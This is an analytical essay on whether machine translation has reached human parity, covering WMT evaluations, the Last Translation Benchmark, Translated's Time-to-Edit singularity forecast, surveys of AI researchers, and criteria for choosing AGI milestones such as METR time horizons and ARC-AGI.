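A single score doesn't show the difference between accuracy and fluency that Popel's team had already noticed in Czech. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional translators re-judge part of the 2024 English-to-Russian contest, with separate marks for accuracy and fluency. The translators judged 497 segments, each in eight versions, one by a human and seven by machines.

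These translators had no time limit and spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters. They found an average of 4.7 errors per segment, about seven times as many as WMT's raters found in the same material.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
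| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

The best machine entry, from the video-dubbing company Dubformer, tied with the human translator on average. Its translations were more accurate but its Russian was less fluent, so the winner would have depended on which quality was measured. A test of meaning alone, like Microsoft's in 2018, would have ranked the machine above the human.

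Part of the difference may come from translators choosing to recast sentences so they read well, which risks losing some meaning. Many clients would accept that loss in a novel or an advertisement but not in a contract. The study covers only one language pair and one human translation. Its machine translation systems date from 2024, so newer ones may have caught up on fluency.

### The 2026 contest

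For 2026, WMT planned to have people judge every system except obviously bad ones, with raters comparing several translations of the same text at once, a method described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). The test texts were also harder again. In *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), a team at the AI company Cohere had people evaluate one strong system's translations of the 2024 and 2026 test sets. Averaged over nine widely used languages, 15.8% of the 2024 segments and 24.0% of the 2026 segments contained at least one major error.

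Some human translators in the contest worked from scratch, and others post-edited, correcting a machine's output. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results for 16 language pairs from WMT's released ratings. Translation from scratch came first of 44 entries, and post-editing came second or eighth, depending on how the scores are averaged.

The averaging method affects the ranking because a spoken document counts as one item, while a software document can contain as many as 37. In the sample that Kanojia and colleagues examined, speech made up about a fifth of the items but two-thirds of the documents. Six machine systems finish above the post-editors when every item counts equally, but the post-editors rise in the ranking when every document does, because they scored higher on speech than on other material.

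First place for translation from scratch is less decisive than it sounds because human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs. The ranking pools all the languages, so the human translators and the machines were not translating the same set of texts. Kanojia and colleagues call the ranking "descriptive only".

PseudoRef, a system entered by Kanojia's team, allows a better comparison because it shared segments with both the human translators and the leading machine systems. It picks one translation of each document from a pool of candidates produced by seven models. On the segments it shared with translators working from scratch, PseudoRef scored 78.0 to their 83.7, a gap of 5.7 points. On the segments it shared with six leading machine systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, it scored 5.9 points below their average, or about 5.3 points below when only the six language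 pairs with human translations are counted. The best machines and the human translators are therefore about level relative to PseudoRef. This comparison is rough because the two gaps still come from partly different texts, but it fits the 2025 results better than the human translators' first place does.

The human translators' scores also varied less between types of document. Those who worked from scratch averaged 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot. These figures again come from different sets of documents, but they suggest that Gemini may be ahead on plain text and that human translators keep an advantage where the meaning depends on what is on the screen or where the transcript is poor.

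Automatic judges can score every translation of every text, but they can disagree with human raters about which translations are best. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that FACET, a judge built on an LLM, ranked post-edited translations best, with an average rank of 1.3, and put translation from scratch at 13.3. Human raters put translation from scratch first. One explanation the paper offers is that LLM judges accept translations that stay close to the structure of the original and give lower scores to the freer choices people make when translating from scratch. A judge with that bias would tend to favour machines in any test of parity.

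### Sentences chosen because machines fail

The Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026, gives a very different impression. Human translations of its 911 evaluation texts pass almost every time, while the best machine's translations pass less than half the time. Much of the gap comes from how Zouhar and colleagues collected the texts.

A contributor enters a text and a correct translation, and the website shows translations of it by up to ten systems. The contributor looks for a mistake the systems share and writes one or more rules describing it. An LLM checks every translation against the rules. The website accepts the text only if the human translation passes and all but two of the ten machine translations fail. Another contributor who knows both languages then checks that the mistake is serious and that an expert translator could avoid it.

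For the sentence about the two nurses who share the men's world record, the rule forbids *sestra*, the Czech word for a female nurse. The human translator used *zdravotníci*, a masculine plural meaning "health workers", which the rule allows.

The table shows how often some of the translations passed all their rules, as judged by the LLM Qwen 3.7 Plus. It also shows the scores that 22 people gave to translations of 317 sampled texts, first without seeing the rules and then with the rules visible.

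| Translation | Passed every rule | Rating without the rules | Rating with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.8% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The pass rates do not measure how far machines are from parity. If eight out of ten systems must fail on a text before it is included, the ten cannot average more than 20% on the collection, however good they are on other texts. The human score is equally artificial, because the contributor who wrote the translation also wrote the rules, and the text would have been rejected if the translation had failed them. A collection of sentences that human translators get wrong and machines get right would give the opposite result. The pass rates are more useful for comparing machines and tracking their progress. The models in the table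 are already a generation old, as OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon.

Without the rules, raters scored the human translations only 4.4 points above Gemini's, even though contributors had picked these texts because most machines mistranslate them. With the rules, the gap grew to 22.7 points. Raters seem to have overlooked many of the mistakes until they saw the rules. If that also happens in ordinary tests, results close to parity overstate how well machines translate. But the rules may also have led raters to care about things they had thought unimportant, some of which may not matter to most readers. We can't tell from the ratings how much each explanation contributes.

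Zouhar and colleagues also gave the rules to the translating models, and the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. A large rise was to be expected, because some rules almost state the answer, for example by saying that *babka* means a pastry in this sentence. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, the rate reached only 13%. They could usually translate well once they knew what the difficulty was, but they seldom spotted it themselves, which was also the problem with Bar-Hillel's toy box.

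### General models and dedicated systems

Dedicated online translation services have fallen behind LLMs. Konstantin Dranch, who co-wrote the 2025 findings, wrote in slides that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex had scored below LLMs on every task that year (Dranch (2025), *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*). On the 2026 texts, Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and reported scores of 68.2 for Google Translate, 81.4 for DeepL and 83.6 for their own LLM.

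DeepL probably scored much better because its newer service also runs on an LLM. Dedicated translation systems used to be networks trained only on sentences paired with their translations. Many now start as language models trained on text of all kinds, which developers then train further on translation. Much of these systems' ability therefore comes from general training, even though they are built for one task.

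Such models can translate well even when they are much smaller. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested a translation model that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. It scored 85.6 on the 2026 texts, compared with 89.5 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 89.2 for Claude Opus 5.5, 87.1 for Gemini 4 Argon and 66.5 for Microsoft's translation service.

Two LLMs assigned these scores, so the small differences may not reflect real differences in quality. One of the judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the systems being scored, and it ranked first. Zouhar and colleagues found that most of the LLMs they tested favour their own translations when used as general judges. In 2025, an earlier Hunyuan model topped WMT's automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters ranked it considerably lower. The 20-point gap between the leading LLMs and Microsoft's service is less likely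 to result from flaws in the judging.

Large general models also get higher human ratings. For about a third of its segments, PseudoRef used a translation by one of five smaller, freely available models, several of them specialised in translation. Raters gave these an average of 65.2, about 17 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same segments. The comparison was not fair, because an automatic measure chose the smaller models' translations and tended to pick ones it overrated. The general models were also probably far larger. Size seems to matter a great deal, because small general models do badly too. On the Last Translation Benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed 1.4% of the texts, compared with 6.5% for TranslateGemma, a specialised model from Google. There is still no clean test of whether the leading LLMs translate better because of their broad training or because of their size.

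We know less about translation quality for languages with little written text. *Hy-MT3* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol scores 94 and 91 on two automatic metrics when translating between Chinese and other widely used languages, but 92 and 72 between Mandarin and a group of languages spoken in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. Either the translations are much worse for this group or one of the metrics is much less reliable, and it is hard to tell which without human ratings. Claims of parity are safest for languages with plenty of training text and plenty of professionals to judge the translations.

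In widely used languages, AI models had broad ability before any system came close to general parity with human translators. Dedicated translation systems had come close earlier, but each did so in one language pair and on news stories, and most of the claims of parity weakened when experts checked them. Good results across many languages and kinds of text came later, from LLMs that could already do many other things. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could write essays, program and pass professional exams, yet the human reference translation still came first in two of the three language pairs that experts marked at WMT that year. Two years later Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people also used for programming and research, was in the winning cluster for 14 language pairs.

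## Forecasts that linked translation to human-level AI

In late 2022, an Italian translation company announced that it had measured how fast AI was approaching "singularity", which usually means the point at which machines become smarter than humans. Its evidence was the time translators spent correcting machine output. AI researchers had been forecasting dates for good machine translation and for human-level AI since 2016, and their dates for the two were decades apart.

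### Translated's countdown to one second

Translated (2022) based its forecast on Time to Edit, the seconds per word that a professional needs to check and correct a machine translation. A translator who spends 50 seconds on a 20-word sentence has a Time to Edit of 2.5 seconds. Unlike BLEU, the measure reflects small mistakes that take a long time to figure out. The data also come from paid work instead of a test set. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers using its editing software, Matecat.

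The average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in 2022, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). Translated set the target at 1 second, roughly what a top translator needs to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. The forecast extends a straight line:

- (3.5 − 2) ÷ 7 years = 0.21 seconds a year
- (2 − 1) ÷ 0.21 = 4.7 years

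The average reaches 1 second in the second half of 2027, counting from the end of 2022. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives 2027 or 2028. It also puts the yearly fall at little more than a tenth of a second, which must be an error, because at that pace a one-second fall would take most of a decade. Marco Trombetti, the head of Translated, was more cautious about the scope, telling TNW that it would happen "within this decade" for the top ten languages and text of average complexity, but might never happen for some rare languages and subjects.

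The line has to flatten eventually, because otherwise Time to Edit would reach zero in 2032, and nobody can check a text without reading it. Suppose instead that the amount by which Time to Edit exceeds 1 second shrinks by the same proportion each year. This excess fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 in seven years, so it would fall to 0.4 in the next seven. Time to Edit would then be 1.4 seconds in 2029 and would never quite reach 1. Both the line and this curve pass close to the 3 seconds that MultiLingual reports for 2017. Translated says its full data are "surprisingly linear" and suggests that this is because computing power and other resources grew exponentially. The forecast therefore also assumes that these resources would keep growing.

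Translated's sample is also a problem because it left out every sentence that translators had not changed. Translated thought these gave no information about editing time, but they are the machine's clearest successes. Suppose 20% of sentences need no changes and take 1 second per word to check, while the other 80% take 3.5 seconds per word. The average across all sentences is 3 seconds. If the machine improves until 60% need no changes, that average falls to 2 seconds, but the average for edited sentences stays at 3.5. The published trend may therefore understate how much machine translation improved. The target of 1 second per word is also strange, because the average for edited sentences can reach it only if correcting a flawed sentence takes no longer than checking a perfect one.

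The company also kept only translations into six European languages, so the trend is not evidence about translation into Chinese or Arabic. It excluded jobs for large customers and sentences that took more than ten seconds per word.

### From editing time to general intelligence

Translated claimed that many AI researchers regard solving translation as "the closest thing to producing Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". It said that language is the most complex problem in AI and that handling it requires an accurate model of reality. The full argument is that editing time is falling, so machines will soon translate as well as top professionals, and that a machine that can do this must model reality accurately and is therefore close to AGI.

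The editing data support the claim about translation quality. Inferring general intelligence from translation quality depends on the claim about modelling reality, which is a version of the view that translation is AI-complete. The data are not evidence for or against that claim, because they measure how long people spent on each sentence, not what else the software could do.

In 2015 and 2016, the translators corrected output from Google's statistical system. They then moved to Google's neural system and later to ModernMT, which Translated offered from 2018. All three were dedicated translation systems, and none gained the ability to do other work as Time to Edit fell by 1.5 of the 2.5 seconds needed to reach the target. If anything, this counts against Translated's argument.

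Calling the target "singularity" obscured the difference between human-level translation and human-level AI. The December 2022 announcement moves within a few sentences from singularity in artificial intelligence to "singularity in translation". Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* later used the narrower term "translation singularity" for AI that consistently matches top human translators at scale. That is a sensible goal for a translation company, but a machine could reach it without being able to do anything else.

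Trombetti's better argument was that machine translation is "a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". This is partly true of methods. TNW gives the example of the Transformer, although OpenAI adopted it about a year after its first use in translation, not "many years" later as the article says. But Time to Edit would have fallen just as far if the improvement had come from a technique that only helps with translation, so it doesn't measure whether a method will work elsewhere.

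Translated also had a commercial interest in the claim. It sells both human and machine translation, and in the same announcement it predicted that requests for professional translation would grow tenfold and demand for machine translation at least a hundredfold. The company also chose the sample, the target and the target's dramatic name. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and few other organisations could collect so many.

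### Where the countdown stands

If the trend had continued, Time to Edit would now be about 1.1 seconds, but Translated appears not to have published a new figure. Its *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* describes a linear decline lasting more than a decade and says the company is still "moving toward" singularity, without giving a number. In March 2026 the news site OKDIARIO still reported 2 seconds as the current value.

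The company has since put more emphasis on errors per 1,000 words. In 2022 it said that machine translations typically contained about 50, falling to 10 after a top translator's review and to 5 after a second review. Translated's *The Power of Languages* gives 2.4 for Lara, its newer translation system. The 2022 and Lara figures can't show a trend, because they may come from different texts and different ways of counting. If they were comparable, Lara's unedited output would have fewer errors than text that two professionals had checked in 2022, and the countdown would be over.

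Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that Lara's latest version narrowly beat leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in blind human evaluations on the 2025 WMT texts. This is the company's own comparison, but if it is right, one of the world's best translation systems is a specialised one. That would count against the view that the best translator must also be the most general system.

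The 2022 claim looks fairly good as a forecast about translation into major European languages. It isn't due until 2027 or 2028, and the best machine translations are already about as good as the human ones that WMT commissions. It was a poor forecast of general capability because it relied on the wrong measure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the December announcement, when Time to Edit was still twice its target. If the average reaches 1 second next year, people will already have been using general-purpose AI for about five years.

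### Translation in the surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In mid-2016, the researchers predicted when AI would reach a random selection of 32 narrow milestones and "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

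The main translation milestone requires translation "about as good as a human who is fluent in both languages" but has no skill at translating. The machine must do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Two other milestones involve learning to translate a language new to the machine. The table shows when the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

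| Milestone | What the machine has to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | Match an untrained bilingual person | 2024 |
| Speech in a new language | Learn to translate it from subtitled films, plus data on other languages | 2026 |
| A newly discovered language | Match a team of experts, using one document that also exists in another language | 2033 |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
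| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking a much larger group of researchers the same translation questions in October 2023. These researchers expected all three milestones to take ten years or less. They gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

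High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, so it cannot arrive before good translation does. Anyone who thought translation was AI-complete should have put the two dates close together, but the 2016 respondents expected AI to translate as well as an untrained bilingual 37 years before HLMI. That standard may be too low to test the AI-complete view, but they also expected AI to meet a high standard, matching a team of experts on an unknown language, 28 years before HLMI.

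Physical work such as surgery, which HLMI also includes, cannot explain the whole gap either. The respondents expected their own job, AI researcher, to be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied. They evidently thought machines could translate long before they could do other kinds of intellectual work.

The forecasters did expect AI to master several language tasks at about the same time. Their median forecasts were 8 years for translation, 9.6 for writing a good high-school history essay and about 10 for answering open-ended factual questions. This fits the view that abilities improve together, at least within language, and LLMs did turn out to do all three.

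### How the wording changed the dates

The survey dates depend heavily on how the researchers asked for them. HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same event, yet their forecast dates were 77 years apart in the 2016 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. One possibility they mention is that respondents had to think about particular occupations, such as surgeon, before dating full automation.

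A smaller change in how the question was asked also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of a milestone, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by a fixed year. In 2023, the forecast for HLMI was 17 years away with the first version and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues averaged the two because nobody knows which is more accurate, so the date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

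The order of the milestones is more reliable than the dates. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median of 7 years until a 50% chance of ordinary translation, and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Neither framing effect is large enough to close that gap.

### Whether translation arrived on time

DeCamp wrote in 2018 that Microsoft's parity result had come well before the year the survey had forecast, 2024. But the survey's milestone required most popular languages and most types of text. Microsoft had tested one language pair on news stories, so its result met at best a small part of that milestone.

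The 2023 post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, judged that machines had not reached the translation milestone by February of that year. In the comments, one reader disagreed after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. The reply cited three bilingual friends who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did. The evidence on both sides is weak, and the milestone was not forecast to be reached until later.

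By 2024, machines could probably translate as well as untrained bilinguals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in WMT's winning cluster for more language pairs that year than the human translations were, and WMT's commissioned translations should be a harder standard than the work of untrained bilinguals. Nobody seems to have run the exact comparison the survey describes, but on this evidence the forecast was about right.

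The other two milestones are harder to judge. The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, even if none tries, and few developers have a reason to teach a machine a language only from subtitled films. The milestone for newly discovered languages isn't due until 2033.

By the post's count, machines had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, when the experts had expected about 9. The post also calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the experts' forecasts. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts would have done worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times as fast (0.29). Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also concluded that the experts had got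 the overall pace "just right". However, 0.21 is only modestly better than the score for always saying 50%, and skill at predicting the next six years may not carry over to the next forty.

### Whether narrow milestones moved the date of AGI

Reaching a milestone on schedule is no reason to change a forecast that already included it. Someone who expected good translation in 2024 and AGI in 2061 learned little about AGI when translation arrived in 2024. An early arrival can be informative, but only if its cause also speeds up other AI work. Faster progress in general training methods would do that, unlike a large purchase of translated sentences.

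The Microsoft result shows that extrapolating from translation to HLMI can produce large errors. If someone had accepted that translation arrived in 2018, two years after the survey instead of the predicted eight, and had assumed that everything else would also come four times sooner, they would have moved HLMI from 2061 to 2027 based on a system that could only translate Chinese news.

AI researchers did not take parity in translation as a sign that human-level AI was near. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060, despite Microsoft's announcement and several other claims of parity in that period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, while the forecast for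 HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The change in the HLMI forecast was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that optimism about narrow tasks was spreading to HLMI.

The large shift came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues also compared the two surveys using only respondents who gave years instead of probabilities, after discarding the most extreme answers. In that comparison, HLMI moved about 12 years closer and the automation of AI researchers about 22. Ordinary translation moved less than 3 years closer, which could easily be chance.

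Researchers' earlier forecasts for AGI therefore did not come from expecting translation or other single tasks much sooner. The surveys had no question about reasons, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them, and one system that can do many things is better evidence about general capability than one more solved task. The 2023 survey also recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, though Grace and colleagues found that this made little difference.

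### The forecast record in 2026

More recent forecasts still vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Translation is one of many such occupations, so a system that outperformed nearly all translators would meet only a small part of this definition.

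The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both dates apply only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Allowing for the other 20% moves the experts' date to the late 2050s, by a rough calculation.

Recent forecasts of this kind have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd underestimated it too. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

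The errors varied by benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. On Cybench, a computer-security test, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Todd's findings give reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, but they don't show by how much. Benchmark scores can rise quickly while AI improves more slowly at the work that is hardest to automate, and that work determines when a system meets the panel's definition.

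Some forecasters have moved their dates in response, mainly because of progress in programming. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means a system so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecast relies on METR's measurements of how long a programming task can be before AI starts to fail at it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. Unlike progress in translation, progress in programming directly affects the date of AGI, because AI companies can use better programming systems to build their next models.

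## Choosing milestones for artificial general intelligence

A milestone is an observable achievement that people choose in advance to mark or predict progress towards AGI. Human parity in translation is a poor milestone, and AI researchers were right to barely change their forecasts for human-level AI after Microsoft announced it.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that general capability is near, meaning within three years. If it is near, the forecaster gives machines a 95% chance of reaching parity in translation this year. If it isn't, the chance is still 60%, because a company could reach parity with a dedicated translation system and enough sentence pairs. The table shows the expected outcomes in 1,000 such situations.

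| | General capability near | Not near | Chance that it is near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Machines reach parity | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| Machines don't reach parity | 5 | 360 | 1.4% |

Success raises the estimate only from 10% to 15%, while failure cuts it to 1.4%.

Machines might have a 70% chance of reaching a harder milestone if general capability is near and a 5% chance if it isn't. They would then reach it in 70 + 45 = 115 of the 1,000 situations. General capability would be near in 70 of those 115, so success raises the estimate to 61%.

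The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, for parity in translation and 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14, for the harder milestone. The second ratio is higher only because success without general capability is less likely. Even if general capability made parity in translation certain, reaching parity would raise the estimate only to 16%.

A task that narrow systems can master is therefore more useful as a necessary condition for general intelligence than as evidence of it, much as airlines require pilots to pass an eyesight test but also check that they can fly. The task must be one that a general system could almost certainly do. Professional-level translation is a doubtful choice, because GPT-4 had broad ability before machines could generally match WMT's human translations. A lower standard, such as a translation that lets readers follow a news story, would be safer.

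### What a good milestone needs

A milestone should be hard for a narrow system to reach, or it will cause false alarms. Systems that could do nothing else reached human level at chess, Go and perhaps translating Chinese news. Which tasks require general intelligence is hard to predict, and Hofstadter was wrongly confident that chess did. One precaution is to offer a prize for a dedicated system that reaches the milestone, and to reject the task if a small team wins.

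The tasks also have to be new to the system. Most of the language models that beat the Winograd Schema Challenge had trained on problems resembling the test. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but not from training on millions of similar ones. A safer test would use tasks that are written after the developer has finished the system and that differ in kind from anything already published.

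The organisers also have to state who the human participants were, how much time they had and what tools they could use. If the work has no answer key, experts should judge it. In Google's study of ten translations, professionals ranked seventh the one that crowd workers ranked first. A claim of parity should rest on an equivalence test, not on a failure to find a difference.

Long, connected tasks reveal mistakes that short tasks don't. Raters who saw single sentences couldn't notice that Microsoft's translator gave one app three different names. Errors also accumulate, so a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often catch them before handing in the work, and short questions don't show whether a machine can do the same.

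A milestone for general intelligence should require one system to succeed in several domains. Suppose there are five tasks with independent results and that, as with translation, a system has a 95% chance of passing each one if general capability is near and a 60% chance if it isn't. It would pass all five with a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%, in the first case and 0.6⁵, or 8%, in the second. That ratio of about 10 would raise the forecaster's estimate that general capability is near from 10% to just over 50%. The calculation fails if the tasks can be divided among five separate systems, because a company that can afford one dedicated system may well be able to afford five.

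Someone independent of the developer should set the rules before the test, including what software the system can use, how much it can spend and who decides whether it has passed. Microsoft's conclusion about human parity in translation, for instance, depended on which human translation it compared its system with.

A test that meets all these criteria may be so hard that machines pass it only after general capability has arrived. Forecasters who want earlier warning have to accept less conclusive evidence.

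### Levels and scores

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" scheme in 2023. In this scheme, a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" requires the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming all humans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* places the systems of about 2024 at "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

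Because the scheme grades generality separately from performance, no improvement in translation alone could make a dedicated translator a general system of any level.

"Most tasks" is too vague a milestone, though, without a list of the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scheme. A developer could pick tasks that its own model does well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general. They prefer five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

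In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues are more specific about breadth. They divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and make each worth 10 points. A system that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
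| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

None of these domains includes translation. The reading and writing tests cover English, and many well-educated adults know only one language. Under this definition, AGI does not require human parity in translation.

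Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90, although it would forget whatever it had learned at work as soon as a session ended. This is a good objection to using the total as a measure of progress, but it doesn't affect the milestone, which requires full marks in every domain.

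Khoja and Hiscott (2025) already read the total this way in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, where they say the framework suggests that "we're already halfway to AGI". Khoja also helped write the definition. But scoring half the points doesn't necessarily mean that half the work is done. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while the score for storing memories stayed at 0.

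The definition comes with example tasks instead of a fixed test, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Developers will find it hard to train a system for tests that aren't fixed in advance. But two assessors could disagree about whether a system had passed, so a contract based on the definition would have to name an assessor. Many of the example tasks are also short, such as the question "Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread?", and give little evidence of how well a system would handle long projects.

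*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels scheme, argues that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes another list of abilities that an AGI should match.

### Time horizons and combined questions

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time such people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes.

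METR's time horizon has an explicit human baseline, and models score higher by completing longer tasks. It also remains informative as models improve, provided METR can keep finding longer ones.

The main limitation is the narrow range of tasks. Most involve software, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a program could score every task in the original set. Models usually do best on this kind of work. A model with a one-month horizon might not be able to do a month's work in another job, or in the parts of a programmer's job that require judgement. Extending the measure to other fields is expensive because, as *BRIDGE* (2026) points out, each new benchmark needs its own study of how long people take to do the tasks.

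A 50% success rate is also a low standard, since few agencies would keep a translator who failed at half the jobs. Suppose a model has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. If it succeeds half the time on tasks that take 110 minutes, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 35 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than 2 minutes.

A 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single system will pass a text-only Turing test, score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers, for example, or describe what it is doing in the game.

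That requirement matters most because it stops a developer from joining four narrow programs together. Each test alone is much weaker evidence of general ability, since language models with little of it had scored above 90% on Winograd schemas by the end of 2019.

Combining tests has a drawback, since the question can't resolve until a system passes all of them. An AI company has little reason to teach its best model an old video game under these conditions, so the resolution date may depend on whether anyone tries.

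Another Metaculus question, on "human-machine intelligence parity", uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, according to AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. Although these count as three domains, they all have answers that are easy to check.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are based on his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help.

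Training on enough similar puzzles apparently did help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how this can be done. A developer has a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the successful reasoning. This can be repeated for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites a version of Gemini 3 that used the test's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither the codes nor the test's name.

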